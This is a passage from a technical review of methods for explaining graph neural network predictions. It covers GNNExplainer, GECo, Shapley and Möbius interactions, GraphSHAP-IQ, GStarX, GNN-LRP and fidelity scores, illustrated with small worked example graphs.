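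Luo and colleagues replace part of each message with a vector of the same length that points in a random direction, which keeps the message's expected squared length unchanged. On average over eight benchmarks, their method matched known explanations better than earlier methods did. Its output varies between runs, so one has to average over many of them. A message in a random direction may also differ as much from the messages in training as a weakened one does. In a linear model the noise averages out to zero, so the mean score is the same as if that part of the message had been silenced.

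*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that explanation subgraphs, and the graphs left after removing them, differ clearly from the original graphs. Its method therefore removes only a random fraction of the explanation's edges at a time, which keeps the altered graphs closer to the originals. This requires many runs and a choice of fraction. Partial removal can also miss redundant evidence. In the 50-node community described earlier, deleting a random half of the edges barely changed the target's score.

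Retraining the network on the reduced inputs avoids testing it on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Funke and colleagues retrained a GCN on Cora using only the words that Zorro had selected most often. With ten words it reached 72 per cent accuracy, against 79 per cent with all 1,433, and with 100 words it came within one percentage point of the full result. However, each test requires training a new network, which, as in the five-network test, may not rely on the same inputs as the original.

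### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the input that is enough for the prediction. Ying and colleagues define the best subgraph $G_S$, with its features $X_S$, as the one with the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is constant because the trained network doesn't change. The best subgraph is therefore the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction.

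Trying every subgraph is impossible for all but tiny graphs, since 100 edges already have more than $10^{30}$ subsets. GNNExplainer instead learns a *soft mask*, which gives each edge a strength between 0 and 1. To explain a predicted class $y$, it looks for the mask that makes this class as probable as possible:

$$\min_M\; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y\mid G=A_c\odot\sigma(M),\,X=X_c\big)$$

$P_\Phi$ is the trained network's output probability. $A_c$ and $X_c$ are the adjacency matrix and features of the part of the graph that feeds into the prediction. $M$ holds one number per edge, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a strength between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient descent adjusts $M$ while the network's weights stay fixed. One penalty grows with the total size of the mask, and another pushes the strengths towards 0 or 1. Finally, a threshold removes the weak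 edges, and the rest form the explanation.

GNNExplainer also learns a feature mask $F$, with one entry per feature. It replaces masked features with random values from the data, because setting them to 0 would hide the importance of a feature whose value is already near 0. In tests on real graphs, Ying and colleagues limited explanations to a size of 10 and five features. On synthetic graphs with planted motifs, they set the size limit to the motif's true size, so these tests didn't show whether GNNExplainer could find the right size by itself. It was on average 17.1 per cent more accurate on these synthetic graphs than methods based on gradients or attention.

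For node 1 in the six-node graph, the best subgraph is the left-hand triangle. On its own, it gives node 1 a score of 1/3, higher than the full graph's 0.22, because it leaves out the edge 3–4 and therefore node 4's −1. The edge is left out because the objective favours subgraphs that keep evidence for the predicted class and drop evidence against it. A reader who sees only the triangle would not learn that the other side of the graph lowers the score.

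The soft mask can be an unfamiliar input, since the network wasn't trained on edges of strength 0.4. Thresholding then produces a different graph from the one the search optimised, so it's worth checking that the final subgraph still gives the same prediction. Versions of the method can also define "removal" differently. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, the mask suppresses messages after the network has computed the averaging weights. Di Mauro and colleagues also ran a version that applies the mask before that step.

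### One feature mask for all nodes

GNNExplainer applies the same feature mask to every node in the explanation, so the mask can show that a word matters to a prediction, but not that the word matters in a cited paper and is irrelevant in the target paper.

In the example, setting node 1's own feature to 0 raises its score to 0.53, while setting node 2's feature to 0 lowers node 1's score to −0.08. A shared mask can only keep or remove this single feature at every node, and removing it gives a score of 0. The mask would therefore show that the feature matters, but not that node 1's own value counts against class A while its neighbours' values count for it.

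Ji, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Perturb More, Trap More*, criticise GNNExplainer for this and propose TraP2, which scores each feature separately at each node. TraP2 makes 1,500 random changes to the edges and features around the target and records the network's outputs. It then fits a simpler model to those outputs, with small changes counting for more, and uses that model's weights as the scores.

On a synthetic graph with two communities, TraP2 found 71.2 per cent of the nodes in the planted motifs, compared with 70.3 per cent for a version with shared feature scores. The test only checked which nodes the method found, so this small difference is weak evidence about the feature scores. In Cora, a two-layer network's prediction draws on about 41 papers on average, each with 1,433 features, so TraP2 would have to estimate some 58,000 scores from only 1,500 changes. Ji and colleagues also ignore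 the signs when they rank nodes and features, so their ranking would still not show that nodes 1 and 2 pull in opposite directions.

GNNExplainer's feature masks can also be uninformative. Funke and colleagues measured the entropy of its masks on Cora. Entropy is highest when all features have equal weight. For all four types of network they tested, it was 7.27, the same as for a mask that gives all 1,433 word features equal weight, so GNNExplainer had hardly singled out any words. For the GCN, Zorro's less strict setting had an entropy of 1.91, which corresponds to about seven equally weighted words.

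### Small subgraphs and evidence spread over a community

Limiting an explanation's size makes it easier to read, but can misrepresent a prediction that depends on many edges. Even in the six-node graph, two pairs of edges tie under a two-edge limit. Edges 1–2 and 2–3 together give node 1 a score of 1/6, and so do edges 1–3 and 2–3. An explainer that returned only one pair would show the target linked to only one of nodes 2 and 3, although both have equal weight in the prediction.

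In the 50-node community, the target's score of 0.96 comes from 49 neighbours that are all alike. Two edges are enough to keep the target in class A, one from the target to a neighbour and one from that neighbour to another of the target's neighbours. Alone, they give a score of 1/6, and there are 49 × 48 = 2,352 such pairs. Any of these pairs is a correct example of a few edges that suffice for the class, but the prediction on the full graph doesn't depend on any particular pair, since deleting its two edges would hardly change the score.

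A soft mask doesn't solve this. If the search treats the 49 identical neighbours alike, their edges to the target all get the same strength, and the threshold keeps all of them or none. If the random starting values favour some edges, the explanation depends on chance. The mask also treats each edge as kept or dropped independently of the others, so it cannot represent the fact that any two edges from a large group would be enough.

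Searching for more explanations after finding the first can reveal such redundancy. A variant of Zorro sets aside the nodes or features it has already selected and looks for another explanation among the rest. Funke and colleagues found that a prediction can have several explanations with no inputs in common. If there are many, the prediction may be better described as depending on the group as a whole.

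### Testing whole communities with GECo

GECo takes communities as its units from the start. Calderaro, Lo Bosco and colleagues (2024), in *The GECo Algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation*, introduced the method, and Amato, Calderaro and colleagues (2026), in *GECo*, published it with further tests. It explains graph classification as follows:

1. Run the trained network on the whole graph and record the predicted class.
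2. Divide the graph into communities by a method that seeks high modularity.
3. Run the network on each community alone and record the probability of the predicted class.
4. Keep the communities whose probability is above the average, and return all their nodes as the explanation.

Suppose the six-node model classified the whole graph by averaging the six node scores. The average would be −0.30, so the model would assign the graph to class B. The left-hand triangle alone gives 1/3 and the right-hand triangle alone gives −1, so GECo would return nodes 4, 5 and 6.

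The tests used GCNs on six synthetic datasets, where the class depends on a planted motif, and four sets of molecules. Amato and colleagues removed the selected nodes, or kept only those, and counted how often the prediction changed from right to wrong or the reverse. These counts are fidelity scores. Removing a good selection should change many predictions, while keeping only that selection should change few. The table gives the results for four datasets as percentages, with a random selection of about half the nodes for comparison.

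| Dataset | Removed: GECo | Removed: GNNExplainer | Removed: random | Kept: GECo | Kept: GNNExplainer | Kept: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or cycle | 92.9 | 47.8 | 41.1 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 41.0 |
| Benzene | 71.0 | 49.9 | 43.7 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 43.6 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 61.5 | 19.3 | 17.3 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 17.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 48.1 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 56.3 |

GECo was also fast, because it runs the network only once per community after the first prediction. On the benzene data it took about 18 seconds, whereas GNNExplainer took more than 700.

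The communities GECo selected were nearly always enough to produce the network's prediction, but the evidence that they were necessary is weaker. On the mutagenicity data, removing a random half of the atoms changed more predictions than removing GECo's selection. This suggests that many predictions changed because the molecules were damaged.

The selections can also be much larger than the motif. On the house-or-cycle graphs, only 30.5 per cent of the nodes in either GECo's selection or the true motif were in both. If the selection contained the whole motif of five or six nodes, it had about 16 to 20 nodes, or at least half the graph. A selection that large is more likely to preserve the prediction when kept and to change it when removed.

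GECo relies on the assumption that communities are the right units. Amato and colleagues report that the choice of detection algorithm made little difference, but the assumption suits their synthetic data, where each motif is a compact group attached to a random graph. It suits the fluoride-and-carbonyl data less well, because a molecule there is in the positive class only if it contains both chemical groups. If the two groups are in different communities, neither community alone contains the evidence for the class, and running the communities separately cannot show that the groups matter together. GECo would still return an explanation, because at least one community's probability is above the average unless all the probabilities are equal.

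The method also doesn't carry over directly to node classification, because a community run alone gives no output for a target node outside it. The rewiring test described earlier is an alternative, since it leaves the target node in place.

### Edge direction

An undirected edge carries messages both ways, and the two directions can have opposite effects. Deleting only the direction from node 2 to node 1 lowers node 1's score to 0. Deleting only the direction from node 1 to node 2 raises it to 0.44, because node 2 no longer averages in node 1's −1 and passes part of it back. Deleting both gives 0, so a single score for the edge 1–2 would hide that one direction lowers node 1's score. Di Mauro and colleagues found that removing directions separately instead of removing whole edges can change which of two rankings performs better.

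In other graphs, the edges have a direction, such as a payment from one account to another. Many GNNs, including the standard GCN, require undirected edges, so developers often add the reverse of every edge before training. Sun, Li and Dong (2025) argue in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* that this damages the explanations. In their example, an investigator following laundered money from a suspicious account can't tell where the money came from and where it went once direction is removed. They also prove that the best undirected subgraph can't have more mutual information with the labels than the best directed one of the same size, because discarding direction from a directed subgraph always gives its undirected version.

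To measure the effect, they built synthetic graphs in which edge direction matters and the correct explanation is known. They compared the usual undirected treatment with one that keeps direction, using the AUC, which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct edge above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| Graph | GNNExplainer, undirected | GNNExplainer, directed | PGExplainer, undirected | PGExplainer, directed |
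|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLink-Motif (direction matters) | 0.793 | 0.914 | 0.778 | 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base (direction matters) | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.769 | 0.895 |
| BA-Shapes (direction irrelevant) | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.962 |

PGExplainer trains a separate neural network to predict which edges matter. Both methods improved by about 0.13 where edge direction mattered and stayed almost the same on BA-Shapes. On real citation and shopping graphs, keeping direction improved most fidelity scores but worsened some. For example, when Sun and colleagues applied PGExplainer to the Amazon Computers graph, one score barely changed and another was clearly worse.

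The comparison doesn't isolate the explanation method, because Sun and colleagues also trained a separate network for each way of treating the edges. A network trained without edge direction can't use it, so an explanation that omits direction may accurately describe that network and still mislead an investigator about the payments. Fixing this requires training a network with directed edges, because a better explanation method can't recover information that was missing from the network's input.

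## Dividing credit among inputs that act together

When inputs act together, removing them one at a time can miss their effect or count it twice. Two invented models illustrate this, each with two inputs: the target node's own features and its neighbours. The redundancy model gives a score of 1 when at least one input is present, and 0 otherwise. The synergy model gives a score of 1 only when both are present, and 0 otherwise.

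| | Redundancy model | Synergy model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with own features only | 1 | 0 |
| Score with neighbours only | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing own features | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing neighbours | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Removing one input at a time makes both inputs of the redundancy model look irrelevant. In the synergy model, it credits each input with the whole score, so the credits add up to 2. Amazon Photo was close to the first case, since its features and graph were largely redundant. The second case can arise near the detection threshold of the contextual stochastic block model, where features and graph can be useful only in combination.

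The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payout among cooperating players, avoids this miscounting. It is calculated by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in the score that each input causes. In the redundancy model, an input raises the score only when it comes first, and in the synergy model, only when it comes second. Each input comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so it gets 1/2 in both models.

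The shares now add up to the score, but they are the same for both models. The models differ in their interaction, which is the score with both inputs, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither. It is −1 in the redundancy model and +1 in the synergy model. Anyone who wants to change a prediction needs this number, because removing the node's own features would leave the score unchanged in the redundancy model but reduce it to zero in the synergy model.

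### Shapley values and Möbius interactions

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs, and let $\nu(T)$ be the model's output when only the inputs in $T$ are present and the rest are at their baseline. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\nu(T\cup\{i\})-\nu(T)\big]$$

The bracket is the change from adding $i$ to the inputs in $T$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly those inputs come before $i$.

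*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only this formula satisfies all at once. The shares add up to $\nu(N)-\nu(\emptyset)$. An input that never changes the output gets 0, and interchangeable inputs get equal shares. If a model is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two models. In both invented models the two inputs are interchangeable and the total is 1, so any method with these properties must give each input 1/2.

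Möbius interactions keep the information that the Shapley value averages away. They give one number to every set of inputs $S$:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\nu(T),\qquad \nu(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}m(S)$$

$m(S)$ is the part of the output that appears only when every input in $S$ is present. As the formula on the right shows, adding up these numbers recovers the model's output for any combination of inputs. In the redundancy model, each input alone has an interaction of 1 and the pair has −1. In the synergy model, each input alone has 0 and the pair has 1. The Shapley value divides each Möbius interaction equally among its members, so each input gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the redundancy model and 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 in the synergy model.

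For pairs, people usually read a negative interaction as redundancy and a positive one as synergy. This reading fails for larger sets. If any one of three inputs is enough for a score of 1, each single input has an interaction of 1, each pair has −1, and all three together have +1. The +1 offsets the excess subtracted by the three pairs and doesn't indicate synergy.

With 20 inputs there are already about a million Möbius interactions. Shapley interactions reduce this number by assigning values only to sets of up to $k$ inputs and folding the effects of larger sets into those values. They equal the Shapley values when $k=1$ and the Möbius interactions when $k=n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs.

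### The shares depend on the grouping

Suppose we split the neighbours in the redundancy model into two interchangeable inputs, either of which is enough for a score of 1. Whichever of the three inputs comes first gets all the credit, so the share for the node's own features falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the model and its prediction haven't changed. With 49 separate neighbours, it would be 1/50. In the synergy model, the share rises to 2/3 if either of two neighbours is enough in combination with the node's own features, and falls to 1/3 if both are required.

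A small share of the credit for the node's own features may therefore mean only that the explainer counted each neighbour separately. No way of grouping the neighbours is neutral. It makes sense to treat them as one input when asking whether the neighbourhood mattered, and as separate inputs when asking which neighbour did.

GraphSVX (Duval and Malliaros, 2021), a method for GNNs, uses the target's own features and the other nodes as players, and samples the two kinds separately to reduce computation. It first adds the features while the target has no neighbours, then adds the nodes with all features in place. With two groups of inputs, this means the target's own features are always credited first. They would get 1 and the neighbours 0 in the redundancy model, while in the synergy model they would get 0 and the neighbours 1.

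Four runs of the six-node model show how much the order matters for node 1. Here the baseline for its own feature is the graph's mean, −1/3.

| Node 1's own feature | Other nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| at the mean | cut off | −0.33 |
| −1 | cut off | −1.00 |
| at the mean | connected | 0.43 |
| −1 | connected | 0.22 |

Node 1's own feature contributes −0.67 if it is counted first. It contributes −0.20 if it is counted last, because node 1 is then averaging over its neighbours and gives its own feature less weight. The Shapley value is the mean of the two, −0.44, whereas GraphSVX's order gives −0.67. Duval and Malliaros report that sampling separately produced identical explanations in their tests, but this example shows that the explanations can differ.

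Grouping can also make redundancy look like synergy. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the bonds of a nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, can contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, which it calls synergy. Its method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into groups around well-connected nodes and measures each group's contribution by removing it. But when contributions are measured by removal, a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects indicates redundancy. In the redundancy model, removing both inputs lowers the prediction by 1, and removing either one alone doesn't change it. In the synergy model, removing both also lowers the prediction by 1, but the effects of the separate removals add up to 2.

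SeeExplainer keeps a group if removing it lowers the score by more than removing an average edge does. A group of five average edges that don't interact would easily pass this test, so passing is weak evidence that the edges act together. Comparing each group's effect with the summed effects of its own edges would be more informative.

### What pair scores leave out

Many explanations consider interactions only between pairs of inputs, because pairs are easy to draw as links between nodes. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove that such explanations can fail completely. Their example has three yes-or-no inputs, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are "yes". Replacing any one input with a coin flip makes the output a coin flip too, so knowing only one or two inputs doesn't help predict the output. The only interaction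 is the three-way one, which is +1/2 when the output is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0.

An explanation limited to pairs has to drop this interaction or spread it over the pairs. Some pair scores are therefore exactly 0, and others are +1/4 or −1/4. The minus sign means only that the output was 0. A reader would take it for redundancy, although no input in this model can replace another.

Aghilar and colleagues propose giving each input three numbers instead. They measure how much the input improves the prediction in every possible context, meaning every set of other inputs that might already be present:

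- Uniqueness is the smallest improvement in any context.
- Redundancy is the improvement the input makes on its own, minus its uniqueness.
- Synergy is the largest improvement in any context, minus the improvement it makes on its own.

If we use the score as the measure, the node's own features have redundancy 1 in the redundancy model and synergy 1 in the synergy model, and their other values are 0. Unlike Shapley values, these profiles don't add up to the prediction. In the redundancy model, the two inputs have a total of 1 each, which makes 2, but the score is 1. Checking every context takes one model run per subset of inputs, and checking only a sample can make an input look more unique than it is. The tests covered tabular models, parts of a language model and chest X-rays, so we don't yet know how well the profiles work on GNNs.

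### Exact interactions with GraphSHAP-IQ

Calculating all interactions among 30 atoms exactly would normally take $2^{30}$ model runs, or about a billion. GraphSHAP-IQ, a method by Muschalik and colleagues, needed 7,693 runs for a network that predicts whether a molecule is mutagenic. The method explains predictions for whole graphs. It treats each node as an input and replaces the features of a node it leaves out with the average over the graph.

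The saving comes from the receptive field, because features outside it can't affect a node's final representation. Suppose a set $S$ contains a node $j$ outside the receptive field of node $i$. In the Möbius formula for $i$, each subset of $S$ without $j$ can be paired with the same subset plus $j$. The two terms in each pair have the same output and opposite signs, so they cancel, and the interaction is exactly 0. If the network then only adds up or averages the node representations and applies a linear output layer, the interactions for the whole graph are sums of those for single nodes. A set of nodes can therefore interact only if some node's receptive field contains all of them.

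In a one-layer version of the six-node model, the largest receptive fields are those of node 3, which covers nodes 1 to 4, and node 4, which covers nodes 3 to 6. Of the 64 sets of nodes, 28 fit inside one of these fields, so 28 runs are enough. With two layers, the receptive fields of nodes 3 and 4 each cover the whole graph, so all 64 runs are needed.

For receptive fields of a fixed size, the number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes, but it grows exponentially as the receptive fields get larger. For one- and two-layer networks, Muschalik and colleagues could explain many molecules of more than 100 atoms exactly with fewer than 100,000 runs. On the mutagenicity data, GraphSHAP-IQ typically reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 100,000 with one layer and about 100 with three. Molecules are a favourable case because atoms have few bonds. An average two-layer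 prediction on Cora depends on roughly 41 papers, so explaining it exactly would take about $2^{41}$ runs, which is more than two trillion. For such graphs, GraphSHAP-IQ has an approximate version that ignores interactions above a chosen size.

Interactions among larger groups of atoms can be the interesting ones, and a list of scores for individual atoms would not show them. In the 30-atom molecule, the nitro group's nitrogen atom contributed less by itself than through its interactions with the oxygens. In a 21-atom molecule that the network had to check for a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction was the one among all six carbon atoms in the ring.

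The argument requires a linear readout of this kind. Many GNNs have one, but others pass the pooled representation through further nonlinear layers. Muschalik and colleagues trained two versions of a two-layer GCN on the mutagenicity data, one with a linear readout and one with a two-layer nonlinear readout. The two networks had similar accuracy and both relied on nitro groups, but the one with the nonlinear readout had substantially different Möbius interactions, including some between atoms that share no receptive field. These can arise because a nonlinear readout can combine information from opposite ends of a molecule after message passing has finished. With such a readout, setting those interactions to zero would be an assumption rather than a mathematical result.

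Even with a linear readout, two inputs that don't interact in the score can interact in the predicted class. Suppose a molecule's score starts at 0, a fluoride group and a carbonyl group each add 1, and the network predicts the positive class above 1.5. The effects on the score add up, so their interaction is 0, but the network predicts the positive class only when both groups are present.

A newer method avoids the condition on the readout by approximating. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, run the network on a small sample of node combinations and fit a simpler model that predicts the output from which nodes are present. This model has a small table of numbers for each node and a limited number of channels along each edge, so it assumes that distant nodes affect each other mainly through the nodes between them. It can also estimate the output $\tilde\nu$ when each node is present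 only with some probability. The Shapley value of node $u$ is then

$$\phi(u)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\tilde\nu}{\partial z_u}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

Here $z_u$ is the probability that node $u$ is present. The derivative is the average effect of adding $u$ when every other node is present with probability $t$, and the integral averages this over all values of $t$. In the redundancy model, adding one input has an average effect of $1-t$, because it helps only if the other is missing. In the synergy model, the effect is $t$. Both integrate to 1/2, which again shows why the Shapley value can't distinguish the two models.

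On small molecules with known exact Shapley values, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact values was above 0.99 with as few as 50 runs of the network. Cosine similarity compares the overall pattern of the scores, so it could miss errors in the smallest scores or an error that multiplies all the scores by the same factor. If distant nodes interact strongly, the fitted model needs more capacity and therefore more runs of the network.

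### Sharing credit along the edges

The Shapley value treats all nodes alike, whether or not edges connect them. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is wrong for graphs. It gives the example of a film review, classified by a network as positive, that contains the word "good" and the phrase "not a bad way". The graph links "not" to "bad" but not to "good". The Shapley value still includes combinations that contain "not" and "good" without "bad", and these lower the credit for "good".

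Their method, GStarX, uses the Hamiache–Navarro value, a different rule from game theory. The rule looks at the surplus when a connected group $S$ is joined by a neighbouring node $j$, which is how much more they achieve together than separately:

$$p(j,S)=\nu(S\cup\{j\})-\nu(S)-\nu(\{j\})$$

It adds a small fraction of this surplus to the value of $S$, does the same for all groups and their neighbours, and repeats the procedure until the values converge. A node's final value is its credit. Groups with no connection between them share no surplus directly. If nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a chain, the Shapley value of node 1 gives a weight of 1/6 to the case where only node 3 is already present. The Hamiache–Navarro value gives this case no weight and lowers the weight of the case where nodes 2 and 3 are both present from 1/3 to 1/4.

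In the film review, GStarX gave "good" a normalised score of 0.115, compared with 0.037 from GraphSVX. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the selected nodes were both necessary and sufficient for the prediction. On a combined measure, GStarX did best on four of six datasets. Its average was 0.573, slightly above the 0.557 of SubgraphX, which uses Shapley values to score connected subgraphs.

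These results support using GStarX to choose nodes, but don't show that it divides credit correctly. Its rule assumes that unconnected nodes should not share credit directly. A network with a deep readout can combine unconnected nodes, and GStarX could then understate their joint effect. The method also scores whole nodes rather than their features, so it can't show which feature of a node mattered.

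### Following the walks

GNN-LRP assigns credit to walks instead of sets of inputs. In the two-layer example, ten walks lead to node 1's score. The rows of the table show which node's feature a walk carries, and the columns show which node the feature has reached after round one. For example, the entry in row 2 and column 3 is the walk 2–3–1.

| Feature | Via node 1 | Via node 2 | Via node 3 | Total |
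|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 (−1) | −4/36 | −4/36 | −3/36 | −11/36 |
| Node 2 (1) | 4/36 | 4/36 | 3/36 | 11/36 |
| Node 3 (1) | 4/36 | 4/36 | 3/36 | 11/36 |
| Node 4 (−1) | none | none | −3/36 | −3/36 |
| Total | 4/36 | 4/36 | 0 | 8/36 |

Of the 11/36 weight on node 1's own feature, only 4/36 comes from the walk 1–1–1, which never leaves the node. Another 4/36 comes from the walk to node 2 and back, and 3/36 from the walk to node 3 and back, so almost two thirds of the "own" contribution travels through neighbours. Blocking the messages between node 1 and its neighbours would remove that part along with the neighbours' own contributions, which means that own and neighbour effects don't separate cleanly even in a linear model.

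Node 3's importance also depends on whether we consider its feature or what it passed on. Its feature contributes 11/36, as much as node 2's, but everything that passes through node 3 in round one adds up to 0 because the positive and negative values cancel.

Walks also show which edges act together. If we switch off edges but keep the averaging weights fixed, each walk contributes only when all its edges are active. Node 4's contribution of −3/36 requires both edges 3–4 and 1–3, so it is an interaction between them, and the Shapley value assigns half to each. Edge 2–3 has no effect on node 1 by itself. Its credit is 3.5/36, half the combined 7/36 from the two walks it shares with other edges, 3–2–1 and 2–3–1. If the inputs are instead node features and the edges stay fixed, the same model has no interactions, because each feature's contribution does not depend on the other features.

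### The propagation rule

In a nonlinear network, the contribution of a walk is no longer a simple product. GNN-LRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts from the output and hands the score back one layer at a time. Each unit (one number in a node's representation) divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, in proportion to what they contributed to it. For a GCN, Schnake and colleagues use

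$$c_{jk}=h_j\,\lambda_{JK}\,w^{\wedge}_{jk},\qquad R_{jKL\ldots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_i c_{ik}}\,R_{kL\ldots}$$

The walk visits nodes $J$, $K$ and $L$ in consecutive layers, where $j$ is a unit in node $J$ and $k$ is a unit in node $K$. Unit $j$ has value $h_j$ and contributed $c_{jk}$ to unit $k$, and the sum over $i$ covers all units that feed into $k$. $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of $J$'s message to $K$, and $R_{kL\ldots}$ is the relevance that has already reached unit $k$ along the later part of the walk. The adjusted weight is $w^{\wedge}=w+\gamma\max(0,w)$, and a larger $\gamma$ favours positive contributions, which makes the scores less noisy.

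In the example, node 2 receives a credit of 4/36 from the output. Node 2 had averaged −1, 1 and 1, so nodes 1, 2 and 3 receive −4/36, 4/36 and 4/36, which are the entries in the column for node 2. Node 3's value after round one is 0, so the rule would divide zero by zero. Cancelling the common factor before dividing solves this and gives the column for node 3.

Adding up the scores of all walks that start at the same node gives an ordinary node score, so one can test how much the detail about walks helps. Schnake and colleagues used each kind of score to remove nodes in an order meant to change the output as little as possible. Walk scores did better than node scores on all seven networks. The gain ranged from about 1 per cent for a model of molecular energy to 35 per cent for a model of a molecule's electric polarity.

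Walk scores describe how the network computed its output from the inputs it had, not how it would behave without some of them. Let $a$ be 1 if the node's own features are present and 0 if not, and let $b$ be the same for its neighbours. Then the redundancy model is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and the synergy model is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. In both models, $a$ and $b$ enter every unit with the same weight, so the propagation rule gives 1/2 to the walks from the node's own features and 1/2 to those from the neighbours, the same split as the Shapley value.

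### Handling large numbers of walks

GNN-LRP originally needed a separate pass through the network for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. Two later methods make larger cases feasible, one by adding up walks and the other by searching for the strongest ones.

One way to find the contribution of a subgraph $S$ is to add up the relevance of all walks that stay inside it. In a network with $L$ layers, doing this one walk at a time takes on the order of $|S|^L$ steps. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) sums the relevance at each node before passing it back to the next layer, so that walks with a common section share the calculation. This gives exactly the same total in about $L|S|^2$ steps. For a five-node subgraph in a seven-layer network, the time fell from 142 seconds to about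 0.01 seconds.

In the example, the walks inside the left-hand triangle add up to 11/36. Running the model on the triangle alone gave 12/36, because deleting the edge 3–4 also changed node 3's averaging weights. Adding up walks keeps the original weights, so the network never has to run on an altered graph. The total leaves out the walk from node 4, even though that walk passes through the triangle. Xiong and colleagues therefore also offer a version that includes such walks but reduces their contribution for each step outside the chosen group of nodes. The best size of reduction varied between tasks, so the user has to choose it.

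The search method finds the strongest walks without listing every walk, by keeping only the best way to continue from each point. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) prove in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* that the method is exact for walks between individual units. For walks between nodes it is an approximation, because the relevance of such a walk is a sum over many units, and the best continuation can differ between units.

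They tested it on simulated epidemics among 1,000 people. A four-layer GCN predicted who would be infected after four steps, and the simulation recorded the true chain of infection. The five strongest walks included the true chain in 94 per cent of cases. Finding the strongest walk took 0.14 seconds, while listing every walk would have taken more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years. Walks are the natural form of explanation here, since an infection travels along one. The approximation has no proven accuracy, and it worked poorly with $\gamma=0$.

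A short list of strong walks can also mislead by leaving out walks that lower the score. For node 1, the four strongest positive walks add up to 16/36, twice the actual score of 8/36. All the positive walks add up to 22/36 and the negative ones to −14/36. A list of the top walks should therefore include both totals.

### How much a reader can take in

The explanations that preserve the most information are also the longest. The table compares them for the 30-atom molecule.

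| Explanation | Length | Keeps | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 30 numbers | each atom's average effect | whether atoms can replace or need each other |
| Single and pair interactions | 465 numbers | joint effects of two atoms | effects that need three or more |
| Möbius interactions | up to 7,693 numbers | every joint effect | nothing about combinations of atoms, but the main points are hard to find |
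| Walks | grows exponentially with the layers | the route of each contribution | what would happen without an atom |

Thousands of interactions are too many to read, so people look at the largest ones. This works well if a few dominate, as with the benzene ring, but badly for a dense community, whose effect is spread over many small terms. Adding up the walks inside the community gives a single number that is easier to interpret.

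It often makes sense to start with a coarse division and refine it only where the answer matters. Four runs of the network are enough to separate the effect of a node's own features, the effect of everything around it, and the interaction between them. For node 1, the runs shown earlier give −0.67 for its own feature alone, 0.76 for the rest of the graph alone, and 0.46 for the interaction. The interaction is positive because being connected to the neighbours weakens the pull of node 1's own feature towards class B, not because the feature and the neighbours both support class A. Shapley values would split the 0.46 equally between the feature and the rest of the graph, giving −0.44 and 0.99, which would hide that the neighbours changed how much the node's own feature counted.

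## Checking whether an explanation is right

Several of the methods described so far would explain node 1's class by pointing to the left-hand triangle. To check this, one can delete the triangle's edges and run the model again. If the prediction changes, the triangle was necessary. One can also delete all the edges except the triangle's. If the prediction stays the same, the triangle was sufficient.

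### Fidelity scores

Let $G$ be the input graph, $S$ the part that the explanation selects, and $p_y$ the model's probability for the class $y$ that it predicted on $G$. The two fidelity scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+=p_y(G)-p_y(G\setminus S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^-=p_y(G)-p_y(S)$$

$\mathrm{Fid}^+$ is the loss of probability when the selected part is missing, so a high value means that the part was necessary. $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ is the loss when only the selected part remains, so a low value means that it was sufficient. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for testing explanation methods, combines the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either of its terms is low:

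$$\mathrm{char}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}^+\,(1-\mathrm{Fid}^-)}{\mathrm{Fid}^++(1-\mathrm{Fid}^-)}$$

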